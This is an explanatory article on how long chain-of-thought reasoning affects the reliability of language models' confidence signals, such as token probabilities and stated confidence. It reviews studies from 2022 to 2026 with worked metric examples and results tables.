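# How long chain-of-thought reasoning changes what a language model's confidence signals tell you

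## Token probability and stated confidence before reasoning models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The answers read fluently whether or not they are right, so users need a signal of how far to trust each one. With a good signal, a program could send doubtful answers to a human expert and keep the rest. Two confidence signals are easy to collect. One is the probability the model gave to its answer, and the other is a number the model writes when prompted to state how sure it is.

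Until late 2024, researchers studying these signals mostly looked at models that answered immediately or after a few lines of working. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (the reasoning trace, or trace) before they answer. After a trace, the answer's probability tends to rise towards certainty whether or not the answer is correct, and the model's stated confidence sometimes becomes more reliable and sometimes less. Researchers disagree about how much either change shows that the model has become better at recognizing its own errors.

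### Three readings of one answer

In this example, a model is asked "Who was the third president of the United States?" and answers "Thomas Jefferson". The numbers that follow are invented.

Answer-token probability is the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its final answer, given everything before them. That context is the question for a model that answers at once, and the question plus the reasoning trace for a reasoning model. If "Thomas" has probability 0.90 as the first token and "Jefferson" has probability 0.99 after "Thomas", the whole answer has probability 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Programmers usually receive these values as logarithms, called "logprobs". The model's probability for an answer is spread over its different wordings, such as "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Jefferson". Lettered multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer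 is a single letter.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a probability or phrase that the model writes about its own answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that begins "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct". *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) asked for a score from 0 to 100 after the answer. Other prompts offer a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". If the model writes "Thomas Jefferson, 95%", it generates the 95% token by token like the rest of the text, and nothing in the mechanism forces that figure to match the token probability of 0.89.

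Agreement, also called consistency or self-consistency, is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. If a model answers a question ten times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and eight runs end in Jefferson, one in Adams and one in Monroe, agreement on Jefferson is 0.8. This takes ten runs instead of one, and someone has to decide when two wordings count as the same answer. When a model answers immediately and its tokens are sampled according to its own probabilities, agreement over many runs approximates the total probability the model gives the answer across all wordings. When the model writes a reasoning trace first, agreement no longer approximates the answer's probability in any single run, because agreement averages over many traces while answer-token probability depends on the one trace that came before the answer.

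Researchers who can access a model's internal activations can also train a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that uses those activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Training the probe requires questions with known answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

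The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. Lower is better.

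The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is again better:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

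AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Some papers instead report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 when a signal ranks answers for rejection no better than random order and 1 when it ranks them in the best possible order.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table shows scores for three signals on those ten answers, using equal-width bins for ECE.

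| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to all ten | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2725 |
| 0.70 to all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 to the right ones, 0.4 to the wrong ones | 0.26 | 1 | 0.076 |

In the first row, all ten answers fall in one bin with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.70, so ECE is 0.25. In the last row, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the seven right answers and 0.4 for the three wrong ones, so ECE is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. The two signals have nearly the same ECE, but of the two, only the last distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones. The signal in the middle row has a perfect ECE even though it never changes. Tian and colleagues give a similar example in a footnote, in which a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

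The two kinds of fault also differ in how easily a developer can fix them. If a model gives 0.8 to its right answers and 0.4 to its wrong ones, a developer can learn this from some questions with known answers and relabel the scores accordingly. A common method is temperature scaling, which fits a single number that stretches or flattens all the probabilities together. If a signal gives every answer 0.95, relabelling can at best move them all to 0.70, which still does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

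Higher accuracy after reasoning can also improve a model's ECE and Brier score without making its confidence signal more informative. If the signal is 0.95 for every answer and accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, ECE drops from 0.25 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.2725 to 0.0925. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the signal still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A fall in ECE after reasoning may therefore mean only that the model answers more questions correctly.

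ECE values from different papers are not always comparable either, because papers bin answers differently. If the example used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, each bin would hold one answer, and the first signal's ECE would rise from 0.25 to 0.32.

### What researchers had found by 2023

Early evidence on token probabilities was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models that had only been pretrained to predict text. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the probability the largest model gave a letter roughly matched how often letters given that probability were correct. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples, but replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

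Kadavath and colleagues tried two other signals that later work built on. The first is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. On short-answer tasks, this worked better when the prompt also included several other answers sampled from the model. The second, a forerunner of the hidden-state probe, came from a classifier added on top of the model and trained, along with the whole model, to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task, so such a classifier can be much less useful on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

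Companies turn pretrained models into assistants with further training, often reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches the model to produce responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly calibrated, which did not surprise them because the training tends to push probability towards whatever earns the most reward. Flattening the probabilities with a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three evaluations. The success of one setting on all three suggests that, at least in those models, the training distorted the scale of the probabilities more than it destroyed the information in them.

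Tian and colleagues then tested whether stated confidence could do better in assistants trained on human feedback. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat, with questions on trivia (TriviaQA), science exams (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the model's probability. On TruthfulQA the figures were 0.350 and 0.445, both poor. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the TruthfulQA figure for stated confidence to 0.198, which fits an old psychology finding that people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The advantage of stated confidence was less consistent for Llama-2, and Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than the other models'.

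This result has two limitations. First, many of the assistants did not expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers. The comparison is therefore between stated confidence and agreement among those answers. Second, the gain was mainly in calibration. On a measure of how well each signal selects which answers to keep, GPT-4's stated confidence scored slightly lower on TriviaQA (0.937 against 0.950) but much higher on TruthfulQA (0.622 against 0.462).

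Tian and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write a step-by-step explanation, before the guess in some variants and before the confidence number in another. Neither placement noticeably improved calibration. But the questions mostly called for recall, and the researchers left open whether their results would hold for problems that need reasoning.

### Reasoning models and thinking modes

The explanations in that experiment came from a prompt. Such a prompt typically produces a short, straight run of steps and then an answer. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, write long traces because they were trained to. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that these traces differ from ordinary explanations more in structure than in length. In a trace, the model explores alternatives, checks a candidate answer and backtracks,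 often using phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", which are rare in the output of ordinary assistants. On the question about the third president, it might propose Jefferson, list the presidents in order as a check, recheck whether Adams came second or third, and return to Jefferson. Special markers usually separate the trace from the final answer.

Many recent models can respond with or without a reasoning trace, and developers call the setting with the trace a thinking mode. Qwen3, an openly available model, skips the trace if the software places an empty thinking block at the start of the response. Hosted models offer a setting instead. In *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide to its V4 models, one field enables or disables thinking, which is enabled by default, and a second field sets the effort. Some services also accept a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use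 for its trace. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to running Claude through OpenAI's software, gives a minimum budget of 1,024 tokens, but the budget has no effect on some models.

The switch lets researchers test the same weights with reasoning on and off, so differences in training cannot explain the result, as they could if a reasoning model were compared with a separate ordinary assistant. A model with reasoning switched off may still write out its reasoning, though. Yoon and colleagues told Qwen3 to reason step by step even with thinking off, so they were comparing a long exploratory trace with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

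Answer-token probability is unavailable for most of the leading hosted reasoning models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* listed logprobs among the unsupported parameters, and Anthropic's compatibility layer ignored requests for them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that logprobs had disappeared, and a reply said their absence from the Gemini 3 series was intended. Outside researchers therefore have to use stated confidence or agreement to study these systems, and measurements of answer-token probability after a trace come mainly from models whose weights researchers can download and run.

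## December 2024 to July 2025: answer probabilities rise after reasoning, right or wrong

Answer-token probability was already a flawed signal when reasoning models arrived. In a December 2024 paper, Pawitan and Holmes measured it along with models' stated confidence from 0 to 100 and their persistence, meaning whether they kept an answer after the prompt "Please think again carefully". They tested three non-reasoning models, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2, and told them to answer briefly without explanation. The questions included 187 on causal judgement, answered yes or no, and 250 on formal fallacies, where the model had to call an argument valid or invalid. Each answer came down to one keyword, and the researchers could look up its probability for the two OpenAI models.

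The median keyword probability was above 0.995 in three of the four combinations of model and task and 0.93 in the fourth, while accuracy ranged from 62% to 70%. Answers with higher probability were right more often, but accuracy was well below the probability except for answers with a probability above 0.99999. The self-reported scores were even less informative, since both OpenAI models gave 100 to every answer on formal fallacies. Persistence varied widely. When prompted to think again on that task, GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers and GPT-4-turbo changed 88%, including 83% of its correct ones.

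Pawitan and Holmes also tried a method that makes a model plan its reasoning before it answers. With this method, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral became much less likely to change their answers, but their accuracy rose by at most eight percentage points.

They remarked that the words before a "yes" might fully justify an extremely high probability for it. In a reasoning model, those words are the reasoning trace. They added that it is hard to know how to account for the probabilities, accuracy and relevance of the earlier words.

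### What a probability read after a trace measures

Call the question x, the answer a and the trace r. Answer-token probability is then p(a | x) without a trace and p(a | x, r) after one, where the bar means "given". The law of total probability links the two:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

The probability that the model ends on answer a is the average of p(a | x, r) over all the traces r it could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. This average applies when the model reasons first. The probability it assigns to that answer when it answers immediately can differ, because switching the reasoning off puts the model in a different context.

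Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 60% of the model's traces end in A and 40% in B. Suppose too that every trace makes its own conclusion so plain that the model then gives that conclusion probability 0.999 and the other answer 0.001. The average for A is

0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.5998

but no single run ever reports anything like 0.6. A run that ends in A reports 0.999 for A, and a run that ends in B reports 0.999 for B.

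Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With two answers, it is 0 bits when one has all the probability and 1 bit when each has half. In the example, the averaged distribution has an entropy of 0.971 bits, while the distribution after any one trace has an entropy of 0.011 bits. Nearly 99% of the model's uncertainty therefore comes from which trace it writes, and the answer token after a single trace shows almost none of that uncertainty. Running the model many times can recover the spread, as researchers did systematically in 2026.

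Reasoning can severely harm calibration. If A is correct, the model gets about 60 out of a hundred questions like this one right, but its confidence is 0.999 on all of them. ECE is about 0.40 and AUROC is 0.5.

The averaged figure measures how the model's traces divide among the possible answers, so it isn't the chance that A is correct either. If A is a popular misconception, 60% of traces may still lead to it, and all of those runs are wrong. Checking whether such averages are well calibrated requires questions with known answers.

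Stated confidence can show the same pattern. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes an earlier finding that a model may answer A with 100% confidence, then answer B with 95% confidence when asked the same question again. The two numbers can't both be correct probabilities, though each may fit the text the model had just written.

The formula does not force p(a | x, r) towards 1. If a trace ends by weighing A against B without choosing, the probability would be divided between them. Experiments are needed to show whether answers become near-certain after reasoning, and whether wrong answers do so as much as right ones.

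### The rise on multiple-choice questions

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, first released in January 2025, took that measurement on MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. (The figures here come from the 2026 journal version.) They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five openly available models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They asked each model to reply with only the letter of its answer, and separately to think step by step, in at least three steps, before giving the letter. In both cases they recorded the probability of the letter the model chose. None of the seven was a reasoning model, and the worked example in the prompt was only a short paragraph.

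The average probability of the chosen letter rose after reasoning in every model. Some of that rise is justified, because accuracy also rose and models tend to be more confident when they are right. But when Fu and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones, the probability had risen for both, and more for the wrong ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise. The smaller gap still makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by average probability.

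As a control in the calibration figures, Fu and colleagues kept only the questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning.

| Model | ECE on all questions, direct → reasoned | ECE where the letter stayed the same, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
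| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Across all questions, ECE worsened for five models and improved for the two OpenAI models. On questions where reasoning didn't change the chosen letter, ECE worsened for all seven. Accuracy on those questions is the same with and without reasoning, so only the probabilities can have changed. GPT-4o's improvement on the full set therefore came from getting more questions right, while its probabilities became slightly more overconfident where its answer stayed the same. Brier scores on the same-letter questions rose for six models and stayed level for GPT-4o.

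Confidence rose in almost every subject, and most of the largest increases were in the sciences. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, yet the probability assigned to wrong answers still rose substantially.

Fu and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Pawitan and Holmes's remark. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so a passage that argues convincingly for option C raises the probability of the letter C. They compare this to the psychological finding that people become more confident in an answer after explaining it.

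One of their examples fits this explanation poorly. The model had to choose which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, and then chose bradycardia as the option that isn't. The choice was correct, and its probability was about ten percentage points higher than when the model answered directly, even though the reasoning implied that the choice was wrong. One transcript is weak evidence, but it leaves open whether the rise comes from the trace's conclusion or from something else about having written a trace. Researchers didn't test this under controlled conditions until 2026.

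In another example, the model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer on a moral question and gave that answer a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. The gap is small, but a program that ranks answers by probability could still use it. We can't tell from ECE whether such gaps are common enough to matter, and Fu and colleagues didn't report AUROC.

### How well the probability still ranks answers

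Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) did report it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. They studied hallucinations, here meaning fluent but factually wrong answers, and began with the same kind of test as Fu and colleagues on three multiple-choice benchmarks. One of their models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table compares direct answers with answers after a prompt to think step by step. The AUROC column uses the probability of the chosen option.

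| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, direct → reasoned | AUROC, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 0.731 → 0.683 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.718 → 0.642 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 0.798 → 0.747 |
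| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.800 → 0.761 |

In every row, accuracy rose, and AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.09. Entropy over the answer options also dropped sharply, to about a fourteenth of its former value for the R1 model on ARC-Challenge. That model, which was trained for reasoning, ended up with lower entropy than Llama on all three benchmarks although it got more answers wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' plots, the R1 model's wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than its answers as a whole when it answered directly. After reasoning, its wrong answers had about the same high probabilities as the rest.

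AUROC can fall after reasoning even if the signal hasn't become worse on any particular question, because reasoning changes which answers are wrong. If it mainly corrects errors the model was unsure about, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the answers fixed. Some of the AUROC values are also based on few errors. Llama answered 97.7% of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions correctly, which leaves about 27 wrong answers.

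The accuracy figures are puzzling too. Fu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.28 on MMLU for what appears to be the same Llama model, which implies an accuracy of roughly 70%, far below 91.6%. Finally, Cheng and colleagues capped the reasoning at 512 tokens, which is short for a model trained to write long traces.

They then moved from lettered options to free-form answers and tested eight methods for detecting hallucinations on trivia questions, factual questions and news summaries. Some methods use token probabilities or internal activations, some have the model judge itself, and some compare repeated samples. With four models, three styles of reasoning prompt and two ways of deciding whether an answer was right, they report a total of 768 settings. They switched off the R1 model's reasoning with an empty thinking block.

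AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 settings (57%), though the number of falls varied a good deal between detectors, as the table shows. Most detectors have 96 settings, but stated certainty has results for only 54. The last two columns show Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the plain step-by-step prompt, on questions about less well-known subjects (PopQA) and on trivia, with answers graded by text matching.

| Detector | What it uses | Settings where AUROC fell | PopQA | TriviaQA |
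|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the generated tokens | 64 of 96 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
| Sharpness | Token probabilities adjusted by internal activations | 68 of 96 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.70 |
| Hidden Score | Internal activations during one response | 53 of 96 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Attention Score | How the model spreads attention over the text | 41 of 96 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
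| Stated certainty | The model's own rating of its answer | 42 of 54 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's judgement of whether its text supports the answer | 68 of 96 | 0.65 → 0.54 | 0.77 → 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between sampled answers | 56 of 96 | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| EigenScore | Spread of activations across sampled answers | 48 of 96 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.68 |

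The two methods that ask the model to judge itself declined most. On PopQA, stated certainty fell from first among the eight detectors to the middle. Methods that compare repeated samples declined less, as expected from the derivation, because different samples can follow different traces. Even so, SelfCheckGPT-NLI got worse in more than half its settings. The Attention Score declined in the fewest settings, but it started only slightly above chance in the two examples.

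One trivia question shows how the two groups differ. Cheng and colleagues asked a model for Walter Matthau's first film. With a prompt that broke the problem into smaller questions, the model appealed to reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia and then gave a wrong title. Its stated certainty was 0.2 without the reasoning and 1.0 with it. When the researchers sampled repeatedly, the correct title, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 answers in one set and 1 of 20 in another. The variation showed some uncertainty, but agreement among the answers would not have identified the right film.

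*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2025) found the same concentration of probability in a wider range of tasks. It tested six openly available models on nine datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic questions. Token probabilities around the phrase "answer is" were higher and more tightly bunched when the prompt contained worked reasoning. Those two words come from a template in the prompts, so their probabilities carry little information about the answer itself. On questions with a fixed set of options, which are a more relevant test, reasoning also lowered entropy, but correct answers still had lower entropy than wrong ones. The probabilities had therefore lost only part of their information about whether an answer was correct, which is consistent with the AUROC values of 0.64 to 0.77 that Cheng and colleagues found after reasoning.

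### Using the probability to decide when to answer

The most favourable evidence in this period came from a test in which the model could decline to answer. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested two openly available 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-32B (from the DeepSeek-R1 family) and s1-32B. They used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers with up to three digits.

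The researchers held each trace to an exact budget, from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. If a model ended its reasoning early, they removed the ending and appended the word "Wait". When the trace reached its budget, they cut it off and made the model answer. They accepted the answer only if the probability of its tokens exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

With the confidence threshold at 0, the models answered every question, and accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. At higher thresholds, a larger budget led the models to answer more questions, but sometimes a smaller share of those answers were right. The average probability of R1-32B's correct answers rose with the budget, even as the number of correct answers increased. Jurayj and colleagues concluded that more computation can help models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

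To weigh the number of answers against their quality, they gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), so answering pays when

p > c / (1 + c)

They tried penalties for wrong answers of 0 (as in most exams), 1 (which they named after the quiz show *Jeopardy!*) and 20. With a perfectly calibrated signal, the right thresholds for answering would be 0, 0.5 and about 0.952. At a penalty of 1, accepting only answers with probabilities above 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores compared with answering everything. R1-32B and s1-32B had improved at similar rates when they answered every question, but R1-32B did substantially better at larger budgets when they could decline. The probabilities of right and wrong answers overlapped more in s1-32B, so two models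 with similar accuracy can differ in how useful their answer probabilities are.

This finding doesn't conflict with the calibration results of Fu and colleagues, because a threshold depends on discrimination rather than calibration. The falls in AUROC reported by Cheng and colleagues come closer to a conflict, but Cheng and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Jurayj and colleagues compared shorter traces with longer ones.

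That difference matters because a budget can cut a trace off before it reaches a conclusion. The model then has to guess, and p(a | x, r) may stay low because r does not settle the answer. On hard mathematics problems with up to a thousand possible answers, such a guess is usually wrong. A low probability would then be a good sign of an unfinished trace, but it would not help detect a finished trace that reached the wrong number.

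Invented figures show how much this could explain. Suppose at a small budget 15 of the 30 traces reach a conclusion, 10 of them right and 5 wrong, and the model gives all 15 answers probability 0.999. The other 15 traces run out of budget, so the model guesses, gives each guess probability 0.3, and gets one right. Across all 30 answers, AUROC is 0.82. Keeping only answers with a probability of at least 0.95 raises accuracy from 37% to 67% and, with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, raises the total score from −8 to +5. But among the 15 finished traces, AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same probability.

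With a budget large enough to finish every trace, the model might get 18 answers right and 12 wrong, again with probability 0.999 for each. The threshold would then accept all 30 answers. Accuracy among accepted answers would fall from 67% to 60%, although the total score would rise slightly to +6. Jurayj and colleagues saw the same combination at high thresholds, with more answers accepted and sometimes a smaller share of them right. In this extreme case, however, the probability no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

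The real models were less extreme, since R1-32B's right answers did gain probability with longer traces. Jurayj and colleagues did not report separate results for traces that had reached a conclusion, so it is unclear how much of the model's good separation of right from wrong answers came from spotting unfinished traces. With only 30 problems, such a split would also have left very few wrong answers to compare.

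## Spring 2025: stated confidence improves after long reasoning

Two preprints from May 2025 found that reasoning models stated less inflated confidence after a long trace, and that in most tests this confidence was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. By contrast, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with step-by-step prompts, models' ratings of their own answers became worse at this ranking in 42 of 54 settings. One might also expect stated confidence to climb towards 100% after a trace, as answer-token probability does, because a model writes it token by token.

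An early sign came in April, when Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions. But successive models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show whether reasoning caused the improvement.

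### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing six openly available reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, to their non-reasoning counterparts. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ to Qwen2.5-Instruct, GLM-Z1 to GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep to EXAONE-3.5. For Qwen3, they used the same model with thinking switched off.

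Two of the six datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions. The other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

The researchers prompted each model to reason to an answer, assess its confidence by evaluating its thinking, and then choose one of ten phrases. Each phrase came with a probability range, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1). For some reasoning models, the researchers forced the assessment by adding a line that began "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process".

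The table shows four of the pairs on the factual questions. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result, then the reasoning model's.

| Pair | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
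| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 71.1% → 76.8% | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 | 51.1% → 53.5% | 0.403 → 0.226 | 0.572 → 0.757 |

Higher accuracy cannot explain most of these improvements. GLM-Z1's accuracy on NonambigQA was seven percentage points lower than GLM-4's, but its ECE was still lower. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on TriviaQA was about 0.85 for Qwen2.5 and 0.77 for R1-Distill-Qwen, while both models answered about 72% of the questions correctly.

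The same arithmetic is less favourable to the reasoning model on the harder questions. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.115, half of Qwen2.5's 0.230. Its accuracy was also higher, at 59.2% against 48.5%, which implies that both models had an average confidence of about 0.71. The reasoning model was therefore better calibrated there mainly because it got more answers right.

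On the non-mathematical part, confidence did fall. Qwen2.5 had an accuracy of 33.3% and an ECE of 0.431, while R1-Distill-Qwen had an accuracy of 40.1% and an ECE of 0.245. Their AUROCs were only 0.522 and 0.537, respectively, and the best of the six reasoning models reached 0.593. The reasoning models were less overconfident on these questions, but their stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

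### The count of 33 out of 36

Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models on six datasets and report that the reasoning model had strictly better calibration in 33 of the 36 settings, counting AUROC as a calibration metric. In the other three, the reasoning model had a lower AUROC but a better Brier score. GLM-Z1's AUROC was below GLM-4's on mathematics in SuperGPQA (0.633 against 0.681) and MMLU-Pro (0.783 against 0.794), and EXAONE-Deep's was below EXAONE-3.5's on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA (0.542 against 0.567).

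Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that multiple-choice options give the ordinary models a hint. For example, a model that calculates 42 and finds it among the options tends to state 95% confidence. If 42 isn't there, the model chooses the nearest option and states 85%. Both figures are too high, but the answer with the lower one is usually wrong, so AUROC looks good, an advantage the researchers call unearned.

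That seems too harsh. When a model's result isn't among the options, that is evidence that it made a mistake, and a program that filters multiple-choice answers could use it. Open-ended questions don't provide this evidence, though, so these AUROC values probably overstate how well the ordinary models judge their answers in general.

Yoon and colleagues also suggest that using only two levels of confidence gives a model an AUROC advantage, but having fewer levels does not raise AUROC by itself. AUROC counts a tie as half a point, so after two levels are merged, every comparison between them scores half a point. This raises the total only if the model had ordered the answers at those levels worse than chance.

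The number of exceptions also depends on the choice of metrics. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5 (0.105 against 0.094), although its Brier score and AUROC were better. Counting any setting with a higher ECE as an exception would make this the fourth.

A more serious problem is an apparent copying error in the preprint. The results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on, including accuracy, are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, even though these are different models. One model's results have probably replaced the other's, which puts six of the 36 settings in doubt. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version still gives the count as 33 out of 36. If the repeated figures belong to QwQ, the last row of the table above is wrong and the main results contain no valid same-weights comparison.

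### Phrases and plain numbers

Supplementary tests give the Qwen3 comparison some independent support. When the models chose a confidence phrase without seeing probability ranges, switching thinking on lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. QwQ wasn't in this test, so the figures cannot be duplicates from the same table. Qwen3 also improved on NonambigQA, but there is no such check for the harder academic questions. Other researchers ran more same-weights tests of stated confidence in 2026.

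In another test, Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain probability such as 0.95 instead of a phrase.

| Pair | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.782 → 0.832 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.163 → 0.133 | 0.688 → 0.841 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
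| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.238 → 0.169 | 0.739 → 0.808 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

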